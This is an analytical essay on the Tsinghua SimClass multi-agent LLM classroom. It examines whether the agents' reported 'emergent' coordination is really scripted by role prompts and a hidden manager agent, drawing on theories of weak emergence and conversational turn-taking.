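# Emergent coordination among language-model agents in a simulated classroom

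## The simulated classroom and the claim made about it

SimClass is an online classroom in which a language model plays everyone except the learner, who is a human student. The teacher, the teaching assistant and four classmates are agents, meaning that each of their turns is generated by a language model assigned that role. Another agent, the manager, chooses who speaks next and never appears on the screen. Computer scientists and education researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built the system. *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that group behaviour arose spontaneously among the agents, which taught together, kept discussions going, comforted a discouraged learner and brought a distracted one back to the lesson.

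Educational software has long used characters that teach, which researchers call pedagogical agents. Earlier ones often ran on hand-written rules and narrow dialogue models, which left little room for natural conversation. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) examined 52 studies, from November 2022 to January 2025, of agents built on large language models. It lists classrooms with several agents among the emerging trends. One example is ClassMeta, whose simulated classmates take notes and ask questions so that the human students will do the same. Another is MAIC, the teaching platform that SimClass is part of.

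*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) gives the usual history of the word "emergent", starting with agent-based models, which social scientists have long used to study how large social patterns grow out of many local interactions. Language models then gave the simulated individuals believable speech. The most famous example is a small simulated town in which Park and colleagues reported both plausible individual behaviour and emergent social behaviour. SimClass is the same kind of simulation, except that a real person takes part and is supposed to learn something.

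### One model, several characters

A language model generates text from the text it is given. It does not retain a character between calls, so each input has to tell it to speak as a teacher. This instruction usually comes in a role prompt, a fixed text at the start of the input that describes the character, its behavior and the format of the answer. Changing the role prompt makes the same model respond to the same conversation as a different character.

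Zhang and colleagues write this as A = ρ(LLM, P_A), where A is the set of agents, P_A is the role prompts, and ρ is the operation that fits a model to a role. In the online version, a single model, GLM-4, ran all the visible characters and the manager. The choice was based on cost and the number of simultaneous calls.

The other half of the arrangement is the shared chat history. Suppose a learner asks what a neural network is. The system sends the model the assistant's role prompt and the conversation so far, then adds the answer to the history under the assistant's name. It then sends the Note Taker's role prompt with the updated history, so the Note Taker can summarise the assistant's answer or add to it. In the published design, the visible agents communicate only through this history. They also share the course material and are subject to the manager's choices, but they don't agree on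 a plan beforehand.

Simply letting models reply to one another works badly. Zhang and colleagues mention three failures known from earlier systems: models take on the role of the character they should be talking to (role flipping), repeat instructions, and give fake replies. They therefore divided the cast into teaching agents and classmate agents, gave each a defined role, and wrote the role prompts with help from experienced teachers.

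### A lesson from the learner's side

The learner sees slides and a chat panel. Each slide has a lecture script, which the teacher agent delivers while the slide is up. In SimClass, human teachers had to supply the slides and scripts. Zhang and colleagues used two courses: *Towards Artificial General Intelligence*, six chapters on the development of AI and on language models, and *How to Study at University*, seven chapters on topics such as academic skills and stress. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025), which deals with the later platform, describes the slide as the unit of interaction, around which the learner talks with the teacher, the assistants and the simulated peers.

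A lesson opens with the first slide and the first piece of script. After each action, the system waits until the learner writes something or a set time runs out, and then the manager agent picks the next speaker and action. The lesson therefore continues even if the learner stays silent. Only the teacher agent can deliver script or turn to the next slide, but any agent can join the conversation. When the learner asks a question, the assistant may answer it, the teacher may then add detail, and a classmate sometimes raises a new topic. After the class has covered all the material and finished a last discussion, the classroom closes and the learner takes a quiz.

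The names of the four classmates largely describe their roles. The Class Clown contributes ideas, livens up the atmosphere and supports the learner as a fellow student. The Deep Thinker raises points that challenge what the class has just heard. The Note Taker summarises the discussion and shares the notes, and the Inquisitive Mind often asks questions about the lecture to get others thinking. Learners can also design their own classmates.

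*AI-Powered Learning*, a Tsinghua University news article about the later platform, includes an exchange that conveys the tone. An engineering student, the only human present, answers a question about aerodynamics by saying they want to use lift to build a flying racecar. A classmate agent calls out that this already exists and is called a jet. The teacher agent then says that nobody will build anything, whether a jet or a self-driving car, without today's content, and the lesson resumes.

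### Four kinds of classroom behaviour

Zhang and colleagues wanted the simulated class to cover the core behaviours of a real one, and they wanted all the talk to stay within the natural flow of a lesson. They used the manager to maintain that flow. To cover the core behaviours, they took four categories from research on classroom interaction.

*Teaching and initiation* covers the teacher's instruction and the feedback or ideas that students offer in return. *In-depth discussion* is the longer exchange of questions and answers through which students understand a concept. *Emotional companionship* means encouragement, emotional support and a good atmosphere. *Classroom management* means keeping discipline, dealing with disruptive behaviour and guiding what the class talks about. Each agent was responsible for some of these four categories.

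| Agent | Teaching and initiation | In-depth discussion | Emotional companionship | Classroom management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Assistant | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Class Clown | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Deep Thinker | yes | yes | – | – |
| Note Taker | yes | – | – | yes |
| Inquisitive Mind | yes | – | yes | – |

Classroom management thus falls to four of the six agents, two of them classmates. One of the Class Clown's tasks is to help the teachers guide the direction of the class when the user is distracted. The paper therefore describes a classmate steering the user back to the lesson as part of the design, several pages before it reports any results.

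### The claim in two versions

The paper has two versions, which differ on this point. The first dates from June 2024. Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) published the second, a revision from November 2024, under the same title at NAACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

| Passage | June 2024 | November 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "emergent" applied to the agents' behaviour | "group behaviors", without "emergent" |
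| Third research question | worded with "emergent" | what behaviours "may arise spontaneously" |
| Summary of findings | the control mechanism "spontaneously elicits the emergent behaviors" | the control mechanism "elicits group behaviors" |
| Choice of speakers | the manager is "spontaneously capable of designating appropriate speakers" | the Session Controller "seamlessly designates appropriate speakers" |
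| Section on the agents' behaviour | worded with "emergent" | "key group behaviors observed during the experiments" |
| Conclusion | worded with "emergent" | agents "collaborate to enhance user experience" |

(The Session Controller is the manager agent together with the parts of the program that feed it the state of the class and carry out its choices.)

The June sentence about the control mechanism is odd. "Elicits" implies a cause, which here is a component the designers built to direct the agents, but "spontaneously" and "emergent" imply behaviour that nobody arranged. The revision keeps the cause and drops both of those words from the sentence, leaving the more modest claim that the controller makes the agents act as a group.

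The change is incomplete, however. The third research question in the revision still concerns behaviours that arise "spontaneously", which Zhang and colleagues do not define. They also still write, in describing the system, that interaction "will emerge as diverse classroom activities", depending on the context. A reader of the NAACL version may well conclude that the behaviour was unplanned, although the abstract and the findings no longer contain the claim.

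The evidence consists of sample exchanges from the recorded lessons, one for each of four categories. The findings list collaborative teaching, discussions, emotional company and discipline management, which match the four categories that guided the design. This is a sensible way to arrange examples but a weak way to look for unplanned behavior, because a pattern that fitted none of the categories had no place in the findings. In this part of the revision, Zhang and colleagues also claim that keeping order jointly is "more effective than teacher efforts alone". They attach this claim to a sample exchange in which a learner tries to disrupt the class, but one exchange cannot show how the teacher would have managed alone.

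### From SimClass to OpenMAIC

In September 2024, three months after the first version of the SimClass paper, the Tsinghua group presented the larger platform in *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They named it the Massive AI-empowered Course (MAIC), in contrast to the massive open online course (MOOC), in which one set of recordings serves thousands of students. In MAIC, each student is the only human in a class with any number of agents. The live classroom is recognisably SimClass, with the same four categories, four classmates and hidden manager, and Yu and colleagues refer readers to the SimClass paper, a companion to theirs, for the technical details.

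Most of MAIC's additions come before the lesson. An instructor uploads slides, models describe each page and extract its main points, and another model drafts the lecture script, which the instructor checks and corrects. The platform also offers a "continuous mode", in which the chosen agents run the whole lesson without student input. Students tended to prefer this mode. In it, the agents have no disruptions to handle and can respond only to the lecture and one another.

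The Tsinghua group tried the platform on the same two courses for more than three months, with over 500 students. A journal version of the report, also called *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2026), has since appeared in the *Journal of Computer Science and Technology*. By then some of the agents had been renamed. *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists a Sparker, a Questioner and a Thinker beside the Note Taker, and replaces the manager with "director agents", which set the pace of the class as well as choosing the speaker. It also divides the work slightly differently, giving the teaching assistant the job of keeping order and mentioning no such duty for any classmate.

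OpenMAIC (Open Multi-Agent Interactive Classroom) is the open-source descendant. The chipmaker AMD (2026), which worked with the Tsinghua team to run the software on AMD hardware, describes it as the open implementation of MAIC and traces its live classroom design to SimClass. The first numbered release, v0.1.0, followed an earlier open-source launch and is dated 26 March 2026 (THU-MAIC, *OpenMAIC v0.1.0*). The project page lists v1.5.0, dated 24 November 2026, as the latest release (THU-MAIC, *OpenMAIC*).

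The classroom has gained many features in those eight months. A user can now type in a topic or attach a document, and the software produces the slides, quizzes, simulations and projects. Agents speak aloud, draw on a shared whiteboard and hold round-table debates. The central arrangement remains, as a "director loop" that assigns each classroom turn to an agent.

The 2024 claim is hard to check because the full transcripts of the lessons in which the behaviour appeared were still unpublished in April 2026. The code page for the original system, THU-MAIC's *SimClass*, still said then that the data would be released soon, and it referred visitors to the MAIC project for the implementation. The role prompts and a few exchanges have been published, and the code of a much-altered successor is public.

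### Two questions

In the flying racecar example, the classmate and teacher agents both received the student's message as input. The classmate's joke acknowledged the tangent and the teacher's reply closed it, which looks like teamwork, but the teacher agent might have replied in much the same way without the joke. In that case, the two turns would only share a common cause. The agents coordinate only if what one contributes changes what the others do.

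Even if the class does work together, the coordination may have been written into the prompts. The teacher agent may build on the joke because its role prompt tells it to, because the manager's instructions favour returning the floor to the teacher after a classmate has spoken, or because of something that is in neither. Agents can coordinate very well by following a script, and six agents without one might make six unrelated remarks, so evidence that the class works together is not yet evidence of emergence. The description of the Class Clown is reason enough to check the prompts before calling the coordination emergent.

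## What separates emergent from scripted behaviour

A conventional simulation runs on explicit rules, so anyone can check whether its programmers specified a behaviour by looking for the rule. Language-model agents are harder to inspect because much of their behaviour depends on a role prompt in ordinary language, which the model fills out with what it learned in training. An instruction to play a class clown specifies some behaviour, but nobody can list exactly what it covers. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) presents this as the great advance over rule-based agents, because designers supply roles, personalities, motives and memories and the agents generate suitable behaviour without detailed rules. It also calls the cooperation in one simulation "unprogrammed". But a prompted agent's behaviour may be missing from the rules for several reasons, and only one of them involves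 the group.

### Five sources of a behaviour

| Source | Classroom example | Programmed in advance? (strict) | Programmed in advance? (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The learner goes quiet and the class carries on, because a timer calls the manager agent | yes | yes |
| Instruction in a prompt | The Class Clown steers a distracted learner back to the lesson, a task in its role description | yes | yes |
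| Implication of a role | The Deep Thinker disagrees with a classmate, although its description mentions only challenging what the class has learned | yes | no |
| Training text | A classmate agent thanks the teacher before sharing notes, as students in written dialogue often do | yes | no |
| Reactions among agents | The assistant stops summarising once the Note Taker's summaries appear, and the two settle into a division of labour | no | no |

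The Deep Thinker's disagreement and the division of labour are invented examples. The others come from Zhang and colleagues' published design or their sample exchanges.

The strict reading of "programmed in advance" covers everything settled before the first slide appears, including the model's training. The lenient reading covers only what the designers wrote in code or prompts. It is useful for questions of authorship, such as whether somebody wrote an instruction that led a classmate agent to insult a learner. But it is too broad as a test of emergence among agents, because it counts any unscripted behaviour as emergent, including thanking a teacher, which an agent can do with no other classmates in the room.

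Training determines only how a model is likely to respond to a given conversation. The conversation itself depends on what the learner and the other agents have contributed, which nobody decides beforehand. Without this distinction, a reader could apply the strict reading and call everything programmed, because an agent's reactions to other agents also come from the trained network.

It is hard to separate the effects of an assigned role from those of the training text. *The Energy Society* (2026) notes that language models can imitate people because their training data contain so much human behaviour, and a model's portrayal of a deep thinker comes only from text about such people. Changing an agent's role can test whether a behaviour depends on it. Thanks that appear whichever character the model plays probably come from classroom dialogue in the training data. If an agent stops disagreeing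 when it becomes a Note Taker, its earlier role caused the disagreement.

Some behaviour is neither scripted nor emergent coordination. For example, an agent may say thank you without being instructed to and without needing any other classmate. Much of what makes such transcripts feel alive may be behaviour of this kind.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on the field, separates scripted from emergent behaviour by whether roles are assigned. One chapter covers teams with assigned roles and protocols, and the next covers emergent behaviour in open-ended settings, where global structure grows out of local interactions. By that division, SimClass belongs with the teams because it has named roles and a manager. But assigned roles don't seem enough to settle the matter, since agents that have them can still develop habits that nobody assigned.

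### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives a definition of emergence that fits simulations well. He considers a system whose parts change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from that rule and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

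Bedau's main illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to work out on paper. The "glider", a group of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so tracing four steps is enough to know its whole future in an empty grid. Another group of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions. People had to run it to find out whether it grows forever, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. The same rule governs both patterns, but as far as anyone knows, only the fate of the R pentomino is weakly emergent.

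Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls a property of a whole "resultant" if one can easily predict it from the parts. For example, no single point is round, but a figure whose points all lie at the same distance from a centre is a circle. Scripted behaviour is resultant in much the same way. Someone who has read the Class Clown's role description can predict, before any lesson begins, that a classmate will try to bring a distracted learner back to the lesson.

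One can apply the definition to a lesson by treating the agents as the parts. The rule of change is then the code, the prompts and how the model turns an input into a reply. The outside conditions are the learner's messages and the random draws used to select a model's words. Bedau counts every accidental event as an outside condition, so randomness does not prevent a derivation.

Almost everything counts as weakly emergent. Nobody knows how to predict the exact output of a large language model without running it, so even the length of the Note Taker's third message qualifies. So does a single agent's reply, if the parts are taken to be the units of the neural network. Bedau accepts this breadth and calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception"; a knife's capacity to slice bread may well qualify with respect to its molecules. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) likewise states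 that "Emergence is cheap." A test for weak emergence can therefore rule out patterns that anyone could predict from the prompts, but it cannot show that the agents work together. To show that they do, a further condition must address the relation between the parts. For example, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, require synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone.

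Philosophers also disagree about whether weak emergence is a fact about the world or about human ignorance. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 objection that a notion defined by what one cannot derive must concern knowledge. Bedau had anticipated this objection in the 1997 paper, arguing that even an imaginary calculator with unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, because no shorter derivation exists. Bedau admits having no proof of this even for the R pentomino, and relies on the fact that everyone's attempts to find a shorter derivation have failed. The claim is also unproven for language models, and people have much less experience with them to support it.

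A strongly emergent property has causal powers that do not come from the parts and their arrangement, and it acts back on the parts. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, which were about twenty-five years old when he wrote. Nothing in SimClass requires strong emergence to explain it, because each message comes from a model call on a definite input, and a complete record of inputs and random draws would account for the whole lesson.

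### Why surprise is a poor test

*Types and Forms of Emergence* equates Bedau's two terms with those of the philosopher David Chalmers, for whom a weakly emergent property is merely unexpected, given the lower level. But a property can be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense without being unexpected. People who have watched many random Game of Life grids know that gliders usually appear quickly, so they aren't surprised when one does, but for most starting grids they still have to run the game to find out whether one will.

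*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, proposes a test of emergence based partly on surprise, for researchers who build lifelike systems in computers and robots. A system passes if the designer describes its local interactions in one language, the observer describes its global behaviour in another, and the observer, despite knowing the design, finds the link between the two non-obvious and is surprised. Simulated nest-building wasps pass the test. Each wasp follows a table that determines where to place a brick, and no entry refers to a nest, yet the finished nests look remarkably like real ones. A robot that follows walls because it both seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails, since anyone who knows those two behaviours can predict the result.

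Simulated birds show the weakness of using surprise as a test for emergence. Three steering rules make the birds flock, and in 1987 this was a clear case of emergence. Ronald and colleagues concede that one could now deny it, because the technique has become common in computer graphics and no longer surprises anyone. The birds still follow the same rules, so the test's result depends on the observer. For this reason, Bedau leaves surprise out of his classification as subjective.

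The test proposed by Ronald and colleagues has another problem with prompted agents. A wasp's table has no vocabulary for nests, so the language of design differs from the language of observation. A role prompt, however, can include the instruction "guide the class back when the learner is distracted", and an observer can then report, in nearly the same words, that the agents guided the class back. Only a reader who has not seen the prompt will be impressed. Ronald and colleagues also suggest that researchers write down what they expect before they run the system, and this is worth keeping because any surprise can then be checked against a dated record.

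### A party that began with one agent

The simulated town of Park and colleagues (2023) is a hard case for these definitions. Its designers specified that one agent wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the agents passed on invitations, asked one another on dates to the party and arrived together at the right time. Each agent kept a record of its experiences in plain language, retrieved the relevant ones, drew broader conclusions from them and planned its day accordingly. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) treats the town as a leading example of social structure that arises "not by design, but as a consequence of interaction".

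The party was only partly emergent, because an instruction called for it. A model trained on human writing would be expected to have the host invite people and the guests mention the party to their friends, so most readers could have guessed that word would spread. Nobody could have predicted from the prompts which agents would hear of the party, who would ask whom, or who would be there at the appointed hour. Those outcomes are weakly emergent. They depended on conversation, because an agent that had not been given the instruction could learn of the party only from another agent.

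In the town, one agent started with a wish to hold a party, and the group's behaviour had to develop from it, whereas the Class Clown's description in SimClass already names the behaviour. News of the party also had to spread from agent to agent, while every agent in SimClass reads the learner's message directly.

### A classroom in which every rule was written

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, by Tamai and Dan of Matsuyama University, presents the opposite difficulty. It simulates 20 students who can take their worries to a chatbot. Each student is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for stress (S), happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI (D). Written rules govern how the students interact with one another. At midday the program repeatedly picks a student at random, who then starts a chat with probability 0.45 − 0.3D and a quarrel with probability 0.02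 + 0.06S. After school, a student whose S + 0.2D is at least 0.5 consults the chatbot with probability D, and otherwise confides in a classmate or keeps the worry private.

The simulation uses a language model only in the consultation. One call answers the student in one of six prompted styles, such as affirming everything or stirring up anger, and a second call converts the exchange into changes in the five numbers. The rules can then spread the effect to other students. A reply that raises one student's stress makes a quarrel with another student more likely, and if the two try to chat before making up, the stress of both rises by 0.05.

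Some group outcomes in this model can be predicted without running it. Without the chatbot, average self-reliance cannot fall, because everything a worried student can do after school raises it or leaves it at its maximum. In Bedau's terms, that is a resultant property. The affirming chatbot's effect on stress did need simulation. Tamai and Dan had written every rule, but further runs overturned the headline finding of their study's first version, that the chatbot lowered stress. Across ten classrooms run for 50 days each, the average reduction was only 0.12. When they shrank the second call's changes to 0.3 of their size in one of those classrooms, the effect reversed, because an affirming consultation now relieved stress by 0.038, while the talk with a friend that it replaced would have relieved it by 0.12.

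The behaviour is scripted at the level of single events, where the rules are fully explicit, but the class average appears in none of them. A group outcome can therefore be unforeseen, and weakly emergent, even in a fully scripted system.

A class-wide rise in AI dependence may owe little to interaction among the students, since each could become dependent through using the chatbot alone. Under the affirming chatbot, average AI dependence ended 0.51 higher than without it. In a further run on one classroom, Tamai and Dan stopped AI dependence from reducing chats and triggering consultations. Dependence still rose to 0.446, just below the range of 0.463 to 0.646 in ordinary runs of that classroom and far above the 0.115 without a chatbot, so most of the rise came directly from the consultations. Interaction among students does affect stress in the model. In a classroom without the chatbot,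 average stress ended at 0.712 when midday chats and quarrels had no effect, compared with 0.485 when they did. But Tamai and Dan say they cannot isolate how much the students' interactions contributed to the final outcomes.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for emergence in a system like SimClass is seldom spelled out. It seems to run as follows:

1. No prompt names the pattern.
2. The pattern occurs.
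3. The pattern needs several agents.
4. Therefore the pattern is emergent.

In one pattern, a classmate agent picks up a learner's tangent and the teacher agent then returns to the lesson. The Class Clown's role description is the obvious objection to the first premise, that no prompt specifies the pattern. A defender can reply that the description gives a task to one agent, while the pattern is a sequence across two. This reply has some force, but the same reasoning would make any exchange count as unscripted, because any exchange described in enough detail contains something that no prompt names. A stage direction to leave angrily does not mention slamming the door, yet nobody would call the slam emergent. The premise supports a claim of emergence only if the researcher fixes the description of the pattern before searching the prompts, including the manager's, for it.

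A sceptic can object to the second premise because Zhang and colleagues show one chosen exchange for each kind of behaviour. One genuine exchange is enough to prove that a behaviour can happen, but "pattern" implies that it happens regularly, and impressions of regularity are unreliable. The first version of the chatbot study described frequent quarrels in the class whose chatbot stirred up anger. When Tamai and Dan repeated the run with complete logs, that class had 35 quarrels, the fewest of the seven conditions. Fewer students were still attending by then, but the rate was only 5.6 quarrels per hundred student-days, compared with 5.3 with no chatbot. It is also unclear how far a pattern would persist if the model or wording changed. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that results in this field depend substantially on both.

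The third premise faces the most interesting objection, which is that a language model can write a lively classroom scene alone, as a novelist can. In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 for every character and for the manager, so the same network wrote both a joke and the reply to it. If a single call asking for the whole scene would produce the same transcript, it is hard to see why several agents were needed.

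The best reply is that the same text can be produced in different ways. In SimClass, the classmate agent finishes its turn before the teacher agent starts, so the teacher may answer differently because of what the classmate said. Whether the teacher's turn depended on the classmate's is a separate question from whether a single author could have written the exchange.

That reply seems sound, but it shows only that the premise could be true. The calls share one network and one conversation, and the role prompts may not make them very different. An author who writes a scene in instalments, switching roles between them, is doing much the same thing as an author who writes it in one sitting. The transcript would look the same in either case, so it cannot settle the question. Evidence about dependence between the calls could, and a comparison with a single model that writes all the parts would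 at least show whether dividing the work adds anything.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because the pattern could have other causes. The manager agent might pick the Class Clown after every disruption and the teacher after every joke. Two agents would then take part and neither role prompt would describe the sequence, but the order of events would come from the manager, which is there to arrange it. Or both agents may draw on the same familiar scene from their training text. A defender could claim only weak emergence, which probably does apply to the details of the exchange, but that claim is no longer about coordination. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* makes the general point that the appearance of a pattern does not identify which rule produced it, and instead examines what happens when one intervenes on the supposed cause.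 The argument needs a premise about such an intervention, namely that the pattern weakens or disappears when the agents can no longer react to one another but the prompts, the model and the order of speakers stay fixed.

Emergent behaviour needs to be described carefully. Zhang and colleagues speak of classmates who improve discipline. According to *Same Method, Different Task*, cooperation and the enforcement of norms exist only among parties who have something at stake and could do better for themselves by acting against the group. A human pupil who hushes a neighbour wants to hear the lesson, and gives up some fun and risks a friendship to do so. A classmate agent has no such stakes, so even if its turns are genuinely coordinated with the teacher's, we might learn little from them about why pupils keep one another in order.

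## How the next speaker is chosen

The visible agents in SimClass speak only when the manager agent calls on them. Any claim that they work together spontaneously therefore depends partly on how the manager chooses who speaks.

### The session controller

In the Session Controller, a component that Zhang and colleagues call the Class State Receptor assembles a description of the class for the manager.

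The description is called the class state:

S_t = {C_t, H_t | R̂}

The subscript t marks a moment in the lesson. C_t is the material the class has covered by then, H_t is everything the agents and the learner have said, and R̂ is the set of class roles. This definition doesn't include elapsed time, so the class state is the same whether a silent learner is thinking or has stepped away.

The manager can only choose actions from a list of functions, which the designers split into two groups. Only the teacher agent can use the tutoring functions, such as turning to the next slide, but all the agents can use the interaction functions, which cover the rest of the talk. Developers can add functions, such as one that displays exercises, or remove them. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed the classmates, switched off the learner's input and limited the manager to tutoring functions, so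 the teacher lectured without a break.

In the notation, the groups also differ in their inputs. Teaching is f_0(c_i, a_0), where c_i is the current material and a_0 is the teacher agent. Interaction is f_n(c_i, a_j, H_t), where a_j can be any agent and H_t is the dialogue history. Only the interaction function takes the history as an input. If the notation is exact, no classmate's remark can change how the teacher delivers the script, and one agent can affect another only in the interaction turns or through the manager. The software may not follow the notation strictly, since the teacher's role prompt mentions a segment of the chat history.

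The manager's task is a mapping from the state to a pair:

L : S_t → (a_t, f_t)

The manager takes the class state and returns an agent and a function. The pair (Note Taker, interaction) gives the Note Taker a turn to talk. The pair (Note Taker, next page) is not allowed, because turning the page is a tutoring function. The same state could well produce a different speaker on another run, even though the arrow implies a single result. This is because the manager is a language model, and Zhang and colleagues ran all their models at the default temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words.

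After each action, the manager waits for a time called τ before deciding again, unless the learner writes first. So when the teacher replies to a classmate's remark, the learner has already had a chance to speak and let it pass, even if the two messages look like a quick exchange between agents.

This arrangement is slow because each turn needs one model call to choose the speaker and another to produce the message. Zhang and colleagues list the delay among the system's limitations, especially when several agents take part.

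### Five decisions in a constructed lesson

The following example is invented but follows the published rules. The teacher agent has just delivered the script for slide 7, which explains how a language model generates text. The roles R̂ don't change, so the table omits them.

| Decision | Trigger | Material covered (C_t) | Latest addition to the history (H_t) | Manager's choice (a_t, f_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
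| 1 | The learner writes | Slides 1–7 | The learner asks whether the model always picks the likeliest word | (Assistant, interaction) |
| 2 | τ runs out | Slides 1–7 | The assistant explains that the model usually draws at random, with likelier words coming up more often | (Inquisitive Mind, interaction) |
| 3 | τ runs out | Slides 1–7 | The Inquisitive Mind asks why anyone would want a less likely word | (Teacher, interaction) |
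| 4 | The learner writes | Slides 1–7 | The teacher explains that always taking the likeliest word can make text repetitive, and the learner says that this makes sense | (Teacher, next page) |
| 5 | τ runs out | Slides 1–7, with slide 8 now on screen | Nothing new | (Teacher, teaching) |

The formula does not determine any of these choices. At decision 2, the manager could have moved the class straight to slide 8, since the learner had an answer and had not asked for more. At decision 3, it could have picked the Note Taker, which would then have summarised a discussion with an unanswered question.

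Decisions 2 and 3 produce what looks like teamwork, as a classmate asks a good question and the teacher answers it. For this to happen, the manager had to give the teacher the turn, and the teacher agent had to respond to the question instead of saying something general about language models. The teacher's response is a reaction to another visible agent, but the manager, a third party that read the whole conversation, decided that the teacher would speak next.

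### How people manage without a manager

The standard account of turn-taking among people comes from Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, who studied recordings of ordinary talk. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), they observe that speakers build their turns from units such as sentences and phrases, and that the turn can pass to someone else at the end of each unit. At that point, the following rules apply in order:

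1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for instance by addressing a question to them, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

Participants apply these rules themselves, one turn at a time. Nobody needs to know in advance who will speak or for how long, yet usually one person speaks at a time, with short gaps between turns. Sacks and colleagues treat this order as something that needs explaining.

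SimClass runs one action at a time, so two agents cannot start speaking together, interrupt each other or fall silent while each waits for the other. A transcript in which everyone speaks in turn is therefore no evidence that the agents coordinate.

For the agents, the manager's choice replaces all three rules. An agent can address a question to the teacher, but the teacher is not obliged to answer, since the manager may call on someone else. An agent cannot start speaking on its own, or continue after its turn unless the manager picks it again.

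Zhang and colleagues describe the choice of speaker inconsistently. They contrast a classroom with systems that follow a standard procedure, and describe it as a group chat in which "agents need to dynamically determine the appropriate speaking timing". In the next sentence, they give that job to the controller. The role prompts are also inconsistent. The assistant is prompted to be "very careful in choosing when to speak", although it never gets that choice, whereas the Class Clown's prompt refers more accurately to "when it is your turn to speak". The published functions include no way to pass, so an assistant with nothing useful to add when the manager calls on it must presumably speak anyway.

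Only the learner can still speak unasked. The learner's power to select the next speaker is weaker, because a question to the teacher is just another message for the manager to read. Yu and colleagues, reporting on the larger MAIC platform, quote a student who once spoke up in the interactive mode, got no reaction, and went back to the mode in which the agents run the lesson alone. A technical fault might have caused the silence, which would have breached the first rule of human conversation, but a manager that moves on after a learner's message would produce the same experience.

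Ordinary conversation is a demanding standard for a lesson. Sacks and colleagues also discuss debates, where the order of speakers is fixed beforehand, and meetings, where the chair may speak after every other speaker and choose who goes next. Human teachers do much the same when they call on pupils, so a central selector is not in itself unrealistic. SimClass is unusual because a hidden agent, not the teacher, has the power to call on people. Pupils learn something about what a human teacher wants by watching the teacher choose someone, whereas the agents in SimClass see only the resulting messages.

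### Other ways to allot turns

The simplest alternatives to a manager don't use the conversation to choose the next speaker. If six agents spoke in a fixed rotation, a learner's question might have to wait for five other turns before it reached the assistant. A random choice with equal chances would give the assistant the next turn one time in six. Neither method would make for a good lesson, but both are useful in research because a sensible exchange under either can't be the result of a clever selector.

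A program can also follow routes that a person has set in advance. Microsoft (2026) describes one such tool, Conductor, in which a workflow can include an automatic software test between an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it. The workflow can then branch according to the test's exit code, a number that shows whether the test succeeded, or stop and ask a person to choose. Language models may do the work at each step, but they don't need to choose the route, and anyone can see the possible orders by reading the workflow. If an agent's review always follows a successful test, that is because the workflow was written that way.

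Zhang and colleagues modelled their manager on two earlier systems in which a language model chooses the next speaker. One is AutoGen, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its group chat, a manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's message and sends it to all the others. The other is MathVC, by Yue and colleagues, a simulated mathematics classroom whose participants are all simulated students. Like AutoGen, it picks the most suitable speaker based on the conversation so far and the role descriptions.

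The documentation of AG2, a continuation of AutoGen, gives a small example. Several agents can each do one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying, and the group has to turn the number 3 into 13. The programmer picks the first speaker, an agent that deals with numbers. The manager then picks the multiplier, then the adder, and so on until the group reaches 13. The programmer didn't specify that order, but did write a description of every agent to help the manager choose, and the goal and descriptions together leave only a few sensible orders. The agents themselves don't need any information about the plan.

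Other designs give the agents more control over who speaks next. In a debate simulator from the developer toolkit LazyLLM, each agent bids from 1 to 10 for the next turn based on its own reading of the debate, and the program gives the turn to the highest bidder. The same toolkit also has a version with a director, a central agent that selects the next speaker and ends the conversation with a certain probability. Running the same characters under both arrangements could show how much a director contributes.

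Bidding resembles raising a hand, except that in a classroom the teacher also chooses among the raised hands. In a hand-raising protocol for agents, the agents would decide whether to volunteer, and the teacher agent or a manager would pick from the volunteers. A pattern in the order of speakers could then come from who volunteers or from who gets picked, and a record of every raised hand, including those not picked, would help to distinguish the two.

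In the Inner Thoughts framework, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, agents are fully self-selecting. Each agent privately generates thoughts during the conversation, assesses its motivation to express them and looks for a suitable moment to speak. This is much closer to the second human rule, but it takes more computation because every agent has to process every message, including the many it will not answer. Designers can compromise by fixing the phases of a lesson in the program and letting agents choose when to speak within each phase.

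| Method | Who settles the next turn | Where a regular order of speakers can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | The program | The rotation |
| Random choice | The program | Chance alone |
| Written routes | The author of the workflow | The written conditions and the results they test |
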